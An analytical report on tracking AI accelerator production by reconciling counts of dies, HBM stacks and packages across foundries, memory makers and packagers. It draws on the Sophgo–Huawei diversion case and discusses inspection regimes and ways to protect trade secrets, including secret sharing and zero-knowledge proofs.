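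An inspector could have begun by asking Sophgo for one of its products, since two or three million 665 mm² dies must be used in something. A laboratory could have opened the product to check that it contained the die TSMC was making. The inspector would then have asked for the packaging line's receipts. If Sophgo had named a packager, that company should have had a record of each delivery and a matching number of finished packages.

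Memory would have provided another check. At four HBM stacks each, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks. If Sophgo had declared an accelerator with HBM, a supplier would have had to sell it memory on that scale. If it had declared a product without HBM, the HBM connections on the die would have contradicted the claim. But a foundry may not be free to look for those connections, because BIS notes that contracts can prevent it from analysing a customer's design file.

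These checks could have exposed the false customer months earlier. The House committee gives only the years of the orders, but if TSMC delivered 2.9 million dies evenly from July 2023 to September 2024, those from the first three months should have been in packages by the end of 2023. A balance reported a month later would have shown that they weren't. A six-week inquiry would then have ended in mid-March 2024, seven months before the teardown became public, with about 1.25 million dies still undelivered.

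Starting from the memory side would have been much slower, because more than half of the 13 million stacks reached China in December 2024, two months after TechInsights' discovery.

Sophgo could have resisted by saying that the dies were in a warehouse in China, where foreign inspectors can't freely enter, or by finding a Chinese packager willing to vouch for them. Firms at different stages can lie together. But TSMC can stop supplying a customer without inspecting its warehouse, and it should do so if the customer can't show where its last million dies went.

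The chip that Sophgo ordered closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the sanctions. Comparing new orders with banned customers' designs might also have caught this order, without counting chips.

Chips without HBM would still escape the memory check. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also had data-centre processors and networking chips made at TSMC through shell companies. If so, inspectors would have to rely on checking the declared product and its buyers.

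### What the foundry rule checks

The American foundry rule of January 2025 was a response to the Huawei case, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The rule partly links a die to its package and memory. A foundry can overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted if an approved packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS favours using the transistor count partly because the foundry and the packager can check it with each other.

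The attestation describes only the package, and the quarterly reports cover only sales, so an inspector couldn't tell whether a packager had used all the dies the foundry sent or only a tenth of them. If the attestation also listed the number of dies received and packages completed, the inspector could compare the two.

In the summer of 2026 there was some doubt about whether the rule was still in force. Warren argued that its licence requirement came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect, though he said that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had complied with it. BIS tightened the same presumption in November, which suggests that it considers the rule in force.

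### Finding the culprit

A gap rarely shows who caused it. In the invented case above, an employee, a driver or the packager's own management could have taken the 5,600 packages, and the totals would be the same. A surplus of dies would have led inspectors to Sophgo, but counting could not have shown that Huawei had the dies. TechInsights needed an actual 910B to establish that, and a prosecutor would also need documents or witnesses.

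This is a sound objection to treating a gap as proof of guilt, but a weaker one to keeping accounts, because inspectors can use them to decide where to look. With matched accounts, they could have asked one customer to show them one product, instead of waiting for a laboratory to open the right chip. The laboratory could do so only because Huawei had let the 910B leave its possession. A government building a secret data centre would keep its accelerators in its own possession, so surplus dies at the foundry's customer might be the only sign that they existed.

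## Deciding which stages must take part and how independent they must be

Comparing two counts can reliably expose diversion only if no single party can falsify both. When the packager in the earlier example secretly made 10,000 extra accelerators, inspectors could catch it because it couldn't account for 80,000 stacks that the memory makers had recorded shipping. If the packager had owned the memory makers, or paid them to leave those stacks out, the two reports would have matched even though both were false.

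### Ownership, government, data and measurement

Two counts can depend on one party in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

| What the counts share | How both can be false | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One company runs both stages and adjusts both reports | Compare with a stage that another company owns |
| Government | A state orders firms in its territory to report matching figures | Get a count from abroad or send foreign inspectors |
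| Data source | Both firms copy the quantity from the same purchase order | Have each site count goods at its own door |
| Measurement | Both counts rely on the same scanner, test program or inspector | Recount a sample with separate equipment |

Ownership is the easiest of these to check, but firms with different owners can still share the other three. A shared measurement can also make a comparison unreliable even when both firms are honest. If two firms use scanning software that skips damaged labels, their totals will match and both will be too low.

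Separate firms can also collude. Normally a memory maker wants payment for every stack and the buyer refuses to pay for stacks that didn't arrive, so their opposing interests keep the count accurate. A secret payment would remove that conflict, and a cheating buyer could afford it. At 24 gigabytes a stack and $13 a gigabyte, 80,000 stacks cost about $25 million, while 10,000 accelerators are worth $310 million at the H100 price used earlier. The memory maker would still have to hide the sale from its auditors and from the staff who packed the goods, and any of them might reveal it.

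### What a shared falsifier costs

Independent checks work well together because their chances of failure multiply. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheater has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another. The chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, but only if the checks are fully independent.

To see what happens when they aren't, suppose that a false packaging report has a 20% chance of getting past inspectors, and so does a false memory report. Let q be the chance that one party controls both reports. If it does, assume that a lie good enough to pass one check also passes the other. Then

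Chance of evading both = q × 0.2 + (1 − q) × 0.2 × 0.2

| Chance that one party controls both reports | Chance of evading both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the second report adds nothing. Even in the 10% row, adding more reports of the same kind soon stops helping. A third report that the same party might control lowers the figure from 5.6% to 2.7%, and further ones can never bring it below 2%. If the third report instead comes from someone the cheat can't influence, with the same 20% chance of failure, the figure falls from 5.6% to 1.1%. Inspectors should therefore look for one outside source before they collect more reports from the same group of firms.

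### TSMC, Samsung and the chip designers

TSMC makes and packages most AI dies. Matching its count of good dies with its count of dies entering packaging can reveal theft by an employee or a driver, which TSMC would want to know about, but not a decision by TSMC's management to make secret accelerators. The company could record 20,000 good dies as rejects and leave them out of the packaging receipts too.

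The HBM comparison is better because the stacks come from other companies, and mostly from another country. But some HBM is made in Taiwan, where one government could in principle pressure both sides of the comparison.

Samsung makes processors and memory and also packages chips, which can make cross-checks weaker, although Digital Today presents the combination as a commercial strength. If Samsung built an accelerator around its own HBM, it would report the dies, the stacks and the packages itself, and inspectors would need outside figures from the customer and the server makers. When Samsung sells stacks to a TSMC packaging line, its stack count is independent of TSMC's package count. Inspectors therefore have to judge independence separately for each product.

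Several reports may repeat the chip designer's own figures, because the designer orders both the wafers and the memory stacks. If the memory maker reports the quantity on Nvidia's order, and the packager accepts the same electronic notice without opening the boxes, an inspector who compares their reports is comparing Nvidia's figure with itself. The four designers that Epoch AI covers use about nine-tenths of CoWoS capacity and HBM, so the figures in most of these records may come from four purchasing departments. To avoid this, the packager should scan the goods on arrival and report the result.

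Google and Amazon also make their accelerators mainly for their own use, so the same company orders the chips and later reports how many it has installed. For those chips, the packager and the server maker supply the outside counts.

### How HBM4 changes the memory count

Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, which controls the memory dies above it and connects them to the processor. Memory makers used to produce this die themselves. SK hynix did so up to HBM3E but uses base dies made by TSMC for HBM4, which is now in mass production, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). SK hynix indicated the same at a TSMC event, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration*. Samsung makes its own in its foundry. According to TrendForce, Micron reportedly planned to keep making base dies on its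 own memory process for HBM4 and move to TSMC for the next version, HBM4E.

This change helps inspectors who suspect SK hynix of hiding stacks. Each stack needs exactly one base die, so TSMC's deliveries set an upper limit on the number of stacks. The limit is loose because some stacks fail during assembly. In the illustrative year, one percentage point of stacking yield is about 80,000 stacks, enough for 10,000 secret accelerators, so inspectors would also have to count the failed stacks.

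If TSMC is the suspect, its own base-die figures can't be used to check it. But TSMC can't make a stack by itself. SK hynix makes the memory dies, assembles the stacks and counts them, so TSMC would need SK hynix's help to hide any. The main comparison therefore still works with HBM4. However, the best outside record of SK hynix's output would now be TSMC's, which would be unreliable if the two companies colluded.

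A second source of base dies would reduce this risk. SK hynix is reportedly considering Intel for some HBM4E base dies, though the company said parts of the report were untrue.

### Three sets of participants

Every additional participant makes an agreement harder to negotiate, so governments will want to know how few they can start with. The table compares three possible sets of participants, assuming that TSMC is both the foundry and the packager.

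| Violation | Foundry and packager | These plus the three main HBM makers | These plus server makers and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee steals dies on the way to packaging | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| TSMC secretly makes 10,000 accelerators | No gap | 80,000 stacks missing | 80,000 stacks missing |
| Thieves take 10,000 accelerators after packaging | No gap | No gap | 10,000 accelerators missing |
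| A buyer sells its servers and displays dummies | No gap | No gap | Gap, if inspectors switch servers on |
| TSMC secretly makes accelerators without HBM | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| A supply chain outside the agreement makes accelerators | No gap | No gap | No gap |

The smallest set is little more than an audit of one company. Adding SK hynix, Samsung and Micron brings the total to only four companies, and it is the first set in which a false report by TSMC's management produces a mismatch between the companies' counts. That seems the right minimum for an agreement about new production.

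All three memory makers have to take part, though. If one that supplied 20% of the illustrative year's stacks didn't, inspectors would have to rely on the packager's account alone for 1.6 million stacks, enough for about 200,000 accelerators. The memory makers should also report where they send their stacks. A large delivery to a packager that keeps no account would be a warning that someone is building accelerators outside the system.

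Enforcing export controls requires the most stages to take part, because in the known smuggling cases the chips went missing after a server maker had sold them. Governments could begin with the biggest owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Starting with these companies would cover up to 78% of the chips, but many of the rest belong to smaller or unknown buyers, and smugglers would prefer to operate among them. Inspectors would also have to count the chips in large data centres themselves, because an operator's own count is not independent evidence of its honesty.

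### Substrates, test machines and other witnesses

A good extra witness handles something that every accelerator needs and that few other products use, and is outside the suspect's control.

Substrate suppliers come close. Each package sits on one substrate designed for that model, usually bought from a separate firm, so 10,000 secret packages need 10,000 extra substrates. Counting substrates also works for accelerators without HBM. But a substrate costs far less than the finished product, so a packager could order too many, claim to have scrapped the surplus, and lose little money. Inspectors would need to see the scrap. They would also need the supplier's own dispatch records, because the orders may again come from the chip designer.

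The time that test machines spend running is another kind of evidence. If final test takes half an hour per package (an invented figure), 10,000 secret packages would occupy one machine for about seven months. The machine's log would record that time, but the packager or its contractor owns the machine and may be able to edit the log. A sealed counter fitted by the machine's manufacturer would be harder to falsify. A cheat could skip final test and find the faulty accelerators after installing them, which would waste some servers.

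Raw materials are less promising. Scher and Thiergart think that intelligence agencies and an international body could set up tracking of materials and components in one to three years, but they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI. Blank silicon wafers aren't specific to AI, because phone chips use them too.

Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in interviews and whistleblower programmes, which they expect to work for claims about chip production, among others. An employee who saw an unrecorded night shift can report it without relying on the company's records. But that employee needs a safe way to speak, which the company's own government may not provide.

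### China's domestic chain

Several companies under one state make China's AI chips. SMIC is the leading foundry, CXMT and the smaller XMC make memory, and packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu can stack and package it. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and builds them into servers. Patel and colleagues believe it also owns and operates chip factories, and they describe SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking equipment, as a company Huawei created. If they are right, Huawei could report both the dies at the start of the chain and the servers at the end.

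Matched accounts could still help the Chinese government, for example to find out whether one of its companies was secretly reselling chips. A foreign government that suspected Beijing itself would have to treat matching reports from SMIC, CXMT and Huawei as a single report, since Beijing could order all three to agree (the last row of the probability table). The state has also invested $2 billion in CXMT through a national chip fund, according to Patel and colleagues.

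Chinese officials could make the same complaint about the other chain. Nvidia and Micron are American, and US rules have already led TSMC to hold back deliveries to Chinese customers, so the officials might treat all three companies' reports as coming from the same side. Taiwan's status complicates any answer, but there is a precedent for inspections there. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

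Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of where the chips' memory comes from, the three main HBM makers could confirm little of this production.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Likely memory | Trace in the three HBM makers' records |
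|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese-made, not HBM | None |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Old sales, or sales to a false customer |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | None |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Sales to a false customer |

About two-thirds of the units would not appear in the three foreign suppliers' records. Half of them use no HBM, so even honest HBM accounts from CXMT and XMC would miss them. The third row is also somewhat uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says that Huawei developed its HBM with CXMT, but that doesn't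 establish who makes it in volume. An inspector would need to know who the manufacturer is to get a second count for comparison.

Slow production makes the accounts even harder to reconcile. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's process takes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. If production held steady at 1.5 million a year, about a million Ascends would be unfinished at any time, and a 1% error in counting them would equal 10,000 accelerators.

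### Foreign equipment records

SMIC can't process more wafers than its machines allow, and it bought many of those machines abroad. The sellers' records therefore provide a count that Beijing doesn't control, but it is only an upper limit on SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity at seven nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At the 35% yield calculated earlier for 400 mm² dies, each wafer supplies enough dies for 24 Ascend 950s, which use two each. At full capacity, SMIC could supply about 17 million Ascend 950s a year, more than 11 times Epoch AI's estimate.

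Most of that capacity is available for phone chips and other products, and outsiders would struggle to detect a small shift. Moving 1,000 wafers a month from phone chips to Ascends would supply dies for about 288,000 accelerators a year. Several designers also share the lines. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon and Huawei both depend on SMIC's advanced production, so a wafer recorded under one company's name could end up with the other.

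Records of HBM equipment would give a tighter limit, because memory is the scarcer part. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues say CXMT can still buy leading equipment from Japan for making the vertical connections through each stack. A list of those machines would help inspectors judge whether CXMT's declared output was too low.

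These limits will loosen as China makes more of its own equipment. Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026) relays a report that an unnamed Chinese company has begun making immersion lithography machines, the type SMIC uses to print its advanced chips. Chinese firms are also developing or shipping tools for assembling HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Sellers also may not know where imported machines are now. Patel and colleagues suspect that buyers may have diverted more than $30 billion worth.

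### Inspectors at the gate

A suspicious foreign government could fully trust a count in China only if its own inspectors, or others it trusts, made it. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with inspections by a neutral third party and gradually let each side inspect the other, or do the reverse if no suitable international body exists yet.

Inspectors wouldn't necessarily have to enter the production area. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 missile treaty, which allowed 13 years of inspections at designated former missile plants. Inspectors stationed at a gate could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, but could not enter the site.

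Counting wafers as they leave SMIC's gates looks manageable. At 60,000 wafers a month and 25 to a box, about 80 boxes would leave each day, and inspectors could open a sample to see which design was on the wafers. Loose dies would be harder to control. Missile inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, but a chip worker could carry dies out in a pocket, so guards would have to search people as well. Gate monitoring would also miss an undeclared factory.

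### Stopping production that nobody can track

The draft treaty would require untrackable production to stop, but a site could restart once the technical body had approved its tracking arrangements. The body would also oversee plants that closed or switched to other products, to keep their machines from disappearing. Moving chipmaking equipment, even between member states, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten favour the same rule and would also track the equipment.

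A halt makes the inspector's job simpler, because there is no longer any legitimate output to subtract. If SMIC may make phone chips but no Ascends, a single Ascend wafer proves a violation. By the IAEA's sampling formula, if 1,000 of a month's 60,000 wafers were Ascends, a random sample of 138 would have a 90% chance of including one. Inspectors would not need to know the yield or trust CXMT's figures. But they would still need access to the wafers, and a government that allowed that access could probably allow the tracking as well.

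China would also have to give up about 1.5 million accelerators a year while Nvidia, by Epoch AI's estimate, kept making nearly 6 million. Under the draft treaty, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, which offers some compensation, but China has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such questions of sovereignty. The rule may be most useful as a threat, because it would give China a strong reason to let inspectors in before its factories had to stop.

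## Obtaining the data without exposing trade secrets

Chip accounts use figures that firms keep from rivals, customers and investors, so even a chipmaker that follows the rules may be reluctant to share them. An agreement has to settle who will see the figures.

### What firms guard, and from whom

| Figure | Who could exploit it | Does a chip account need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Rival foundries and designers | No, but counts of good and bad dies reveal it |
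| Customer allocations | Rival designers, investors | A code for the next holder is enough until a gap appears |
| Prices | Customers and rivals | No |
| Capacity | Rivals planning new factories, customers negotiating prices | No |
| Product timing | Rival designers | Partly, because each account has to name the chip model |

The Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* describes yield as a key indicator of a chipmaker's manufacturing ability. Yield also reveals costs. If a wafer costs $20,000, each usable die in the illustrative chain costs its designer $496 at a 65% yield and $461 at 70%.

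Allocations are sensitive partly because dies leave the foundry about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the accelerators that contain them. Anyone who saw current allocations could forecast Nvidia's revenue and trade on that forecast.

Memory makers have an extra reason to be cautious about sharing data. A source in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) said that leaks about inventory and prices do more harm to memory makers than to foundries, because one memory design goes into many devices. A buyer who knows that one maker has a full warehouse can demand a discount or buy from another.

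### Competition law and protected technology

Any exchange of production figures between the three main HBM makers would also be risky because all three once belonged to a price-fixing cartel. The European Commission's *Commission fines DRAM producers € 331 million for price cartel* (2010) describes a cartel that ran from 1998 to 2002 in DRAM, the memory that is stacked to make HBM. Its members, including Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix) and Micron, coordinated prices by sharing secret information, mostly in pairs. Micron escaped a fine by reporting the others. American fines for the same conduct came to about $730 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*.

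In November 2026 an American judge, Noël Wise, refused to dismiss a new lawsuit accusing the same three companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM (LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026)). The ruling does not decide whether they did. The evidence includes a customer's report, directly relevant to chip accounts, that all three had begun almost simultaneously to send buyers nearly identical questionnaires about how they would use the memory (TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026)). According to Tom's Hardware, the makers vetted customers to stop hoarding and resale.

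An inspector would want memory makers to ask their customers that question. If the makers agreed to ask it, a court might treat the agreement as evidence of collusion. Governments should therefore require the makers by law to ask it, and should collect the answers themselves. Competition law doesn't generally stop a firm from reporting its output to a government. The danger is that the figures, or totals that reveal them, will reach the firm's rivals.

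Until 2023, American antitrust agencies offered health-care firms a safe way to pool price and cost data, and other industries used it as a guide. An outside party had to collect the data, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, with no firm accounting for more than a quarter of it. A statistic covering three HBM makers could not meet the five-firm minimum.

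Taiwan and South Korea have separate laws to keep chip technology from leaving the country. Taiwan's National Security Act makes it a crime to pass trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to foreign powers, and the official list includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and finer. South Korean firms must get government approval, or at least notify the government, before exporting designated technology, which includes advanced memory processes. A count of stacks is probably not technology under these laws, but a test program or raw test measurements might be, so inspectors who need them to check for understated yield should expect to read them inside the factory.

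### What chipmakers withheld in 2021

The US Commerce Department has already tried asking the whole chip supply chain for data at once. In September 2021, during a shortage that had stopped car factories, it asked chipmakers and their customers to answer a long, voluntary questionnaire by 8 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) lists the questions. The bureau asked chipmakers for the past month's sales of the products with the longest backlogs, where each was made and packaged, and its top three customers and their shares of its sales. It also asked about production times, spare capacity and stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming goods.

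A chip account must include those stocks in units, but the bureau asked for them in days of supply and did not ask about yield. Firms could file a confidential version of their responses for the government and a redacted one for the public.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) still objected that contracts often oblige chipmakers to protect customers' identities, that production levels are proprietary, and that disclosure could be extremely damaging. It also complained that the department hadn't explained how it would use the data. TSMC said in October that it would not hand over confidential client information, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021).

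Most large chipmakers did reply, but they left out some information. The next table draws on *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data* (Kim, Kim and Jung), Lee and Yang, and *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (The Nation Thailand, 2021).

| Firm | What it reportedly left out | What a chip account would lack |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Customer data | Next holder of the dies |
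| Samsung | Customer data and stock volumes | Next holder and closing stock |
| SK hynix | Stocks by product; it gave them by use, such as computers | A separate figure for HBM |
| Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry | Order backlog, product attributes and the past month's sales | Models and shipments |
| ASE, a Taiwanese packager | Most of the public form; it attached a sheet that the public couldn't open | Unknown |

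Samsung said its contracts didn't allow it to name customers. Hyundai and Kia reportedly decided not to answer at all, after consulting the South Korean government.

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel answers. She told Bloomberg that the government had to find out where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them. There is no public sign that she carried out the threat. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported more than 150 responses, praised their quality, and said the department was pursuing firms that had given little or nothing. The report gave only combined figures, such as a fall in buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips from 40 days in 2019 to fewer than five in 2021.

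Even this limited exercise drew political criticism. SemiWiki reported that Chinese state media called TSMC's reply a surrender, although an analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* thought the reply contained little beyond a forecast that was already public.

The 2021 answers were good enough to find bottlenecks, but not to reconcile chip counts between stages. A voluntary request seems unlikely to produce better ones. Offering companies money in exchange for data may work better. When the United States offered chip factory subsidies in 2023, it asked applicants for wafer numbers, production volumes, yields and expected prices, according to KED Global. South Korean companies complained, but Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC eventually accepted subsidies. How much they disclosed to get them isn't public.

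### From full reports to a trusted accountant

| Method | Who sees a firm's figures | What the other governments learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports to an inspectorate | Inspectorate's analysts | Whatever the inspectorate tells them | One leak can expose every firm |
| Inspection on the premises | Visiting inspectors | Their findings | Someone still has to compare figures between sites |
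| Trusted accountant | Accountant | Size of each gap | Every party has to trust the accountant |
| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody outside the firm | Size of each gap | Nobody can notice an implausible figure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody outside the firm | Whether the gap is below the threshold | The same, and a yes or no gives little help in tracing a gap |

The IAEA uses **full reports**. Its agreements require it to protect commercial secrets, and governments have agreed to disclose a good deal on those terms. Baker points out that nearly all countries agreed to reveal the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

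The firm will worry about who else receives its reports. NIST, which runs the American subsidy programme, says that trade secrets are exempt from public release, but that the programme may share applicants' data with other parts of the government. By law, the programme coordinates with the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, among others. A Taiwanese or South Korean firm might reasonably want stricter terms.

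The best-known failure to keep inspections separate from spying involved UNSCOM, the United Nations body that searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes in the 1990s. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and its inspectors never returned to Iraq. Later that year the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, and a chip inspectorate should also employ its own.

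**Inspection on the premises** keeps the records in the building. This has worked at uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuges are kept secret for commercial reasons and because they can make bomb material. In 1983 the countries that owned the technology agreed to let IAEA inspectors into the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. The most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs came from an employee, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who took them from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s.

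Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site facing a challenge inspection can cover equipment and log off its computers. It can insist that tests on samples show only whether a banned chemical is present, which protects the recipes of legal products. In a chip factory, inspectors could similarly record that a wafer map has all 62 entries without copying the results. They should also leave their phones outside. Cankaya notes that the suspects in the 2025 theft of TSMC's process secrets had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on the company's screens.

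Governments will still argue about the number of visits. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both figures were judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

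A trusted accountant would collect the figures from every firm and report only the discrepancies. Many chipmakers already do something similar for market research by sending sales figures to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which publishes combined totals. In its 2021 submission, Infineon proposed a platform for sharing demand data anonymously, SemiWiki reports.

The accountant would need to release more data when a gap crossed the threshold, because inspectors can't trace missing packages from a single number. Firms could agree in advance that the accountant would then release only the records for one site, one chip model and one period. Using an accountant seems the best arrangement among allies, because it is simple and an experienced accountant may notice a suspicious figure even when the totals balance. But the United States and China might not agree on an accountant, and the last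 two methods are meant for that situation.

### Computing a gap that no firm can see into

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another their individual figures. Danish sugar beet farmers used it in 2008 to trade production contracts without revealing their bids to the sugar company. The simplest form for a chip account is secret sharing, in which each firm splits its figure into random-looking pieces.

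Suppose memory maker A ships 50 HBM stacks to a packager and memory maker B ships 38. The packager says it has used 80 stacks, eight in each of ten packages. The gap is 50 + 38 − 80 = 8 stacks, enough for one package.

To calculate this secretly, the firms add or subtract 100 until every number is between 0 and 99, so 131 becomes 31 and −80 becomes 20. Each firm picks two random numbers in that range, then chooses a third so that the three add up to its own figure under the same rule. It keeps one of these numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of the other two firms.

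| Figure | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by packager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 50 | 17 | 64 | 69 |
| B's 38 | 81 | 5 | 52 |
| Packager's −80, written as 20 | 33 | 90 | 97 |
| **Column total, last two digits** | **31** | **59** | **18** |

Each firm announces only its column total. The three totals add up to 108, whose last two digits are 08, so eight stacks are missing. (The firms would read a result above 50 as negative, so 97 would mean −3.) Maker A has seen an 81 from B and a 33 from the packager, but each was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the true figures were. A real account would need more digits, but a computer could do the arithmetic in almost no time.

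The result can still reveal a company's figure. If A and the packager share their figures, they can work out B's 38 from the 50, the 80 and the gap of eight. In this example the packager already knew B's figure because it received the goods. The method is therefore more useful for hiding the memory makers' figures from each other than from their customer.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** can hide even the size of the gap. Each firm first publishes a commitment to its figure, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the figure from the commitment, and the firm can't change it afterwards. In some schemes anyone can combine two commitments, without opening them, into a commitment to the sum:

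C(a) × C(b) = C(a + b)

Inspectors could combine the commitments for stock, receipts and shipments in this way to get a commitment to the gap. The packager would then prove mathematically that the gap is below the alarm threshold. The memory maker and the packager should both sign the commitment for each delivery, so that the packager can't understate its receipts. A firm has to know the gap to construct the proof alone. If a balance covers several firms that keep their figures from each other, they would have to construct the proof jointly, which is more complicated.

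A weekly yes-or-no answer would also discard the small gaps that a cumulative sum test adds up, so someone could avoid detection by diverting a few chips at a time. The packager should instead prove that its cumulative score is below the limit and that it updated the score correctly.

### False figures in a correct calculation

None of these methods prevents a company from entering a false figure. Suppose the packager in the example built 11 packages, shipped ten and kept one. If it reports the eleventh as a failure, it enters 88 stacks instead of 80, and the gap is zero. The secret sharing would still work as designed, and so would a zero-knowledge proof. Alternatively, Maker B could take a bribe to enter 30 stacks instead of 38, which would also make the gap zero.

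Basic secret sharing also lets a cheating firm falsify the sum instead of its own figure. If the packager announced a column total of 10 instead of 18, the three totals would add up to 100 and the gap would disappear. Stronger versions attach a check to every share so that the other firms would notice a false total.

Keeping the data secret can make it safer for a firm to lie. An analyst with full reports might ask why a packager's failures had risen by a third in one quarter, but in a secret calculation nobody sees the failures. Random inspections can make up for much of this. A firm would commit to a record of what is in every box and scrap bin, and inspectors would then choose a few to open and count. The firm would have to reveal only the figures for those few, and couldn't change them after learning which ones the inspectors had picked. Publishing a fingerprint of the chip IDs would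 likewise keep the firm from changing the IDs later.

Whistleblowing by staff is another check that exposes few trade secrets, because someone can report a hidden production run without revealing the yield. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and private reporting, and note that these need no new technology.

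### The least data, and what repeated answers reveal

An inspector can run the alarm test with two totals instead of the five separate quantities in the packaging line's balance. One total is opening stock plus receipts, and the other is everything shipped, scrapped or still in stock. In the illustrative year, both come to 1,162,500.

If the packager reported only the two totals, nobody outside the plant would learn its yield, sales or stock. Inspectors would check the figures that make up the totals on site. The same approach works for the full count of dies at wafer test, which doesn't depend on yield. An outside body would need the two totals for each site, chip model and period, plus a coded record of each transfer so it could match senders with receivers. It wouldn't need prices, capacity or customers' names.

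The threshold can reveal a secret too. A rival that saw the careful line's alarm threshold of 5,155 packages, and knew how accurate such counts usually are, could work out that the line starts about a million packages a year. Publishing the gap in standard errors would be safer. A gap of 12,000 packages on that line would appear as 3.8, which is clearly an alarm but doesn't show how big the plant is. The inspectorate would also need to know whether the gap exceeded the number of accelerators that governments consider dangerous.

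A series of answers can reveal a trade secret even if each answer alone is harmless. If the three HBM makers' quarterly total were 2 million stacks, and SK hynix had supplied 1.2 million, it would know that its two rivals had supplied a combined 800,000. If Samsung then stopped production for a quarter, SK hynix could work out Micron's exact figure from the next total. Yes-or-no answers can also reveal exact figures. Someone who can choose a new threshold for each question can determine the exact size of a gap between 0 and 8,191 packages in 13 questions, by halving the range each time. The agreement should therefore fix the thresholds and reporting dates in advance, and rivals should not receive totals.

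Daley warns that analysts can combine even narrow reports with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, and that better AI will let them extract more from the same records later. Daley describes a vicious circle in which firms and governments restrict data because they fear such inferences, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

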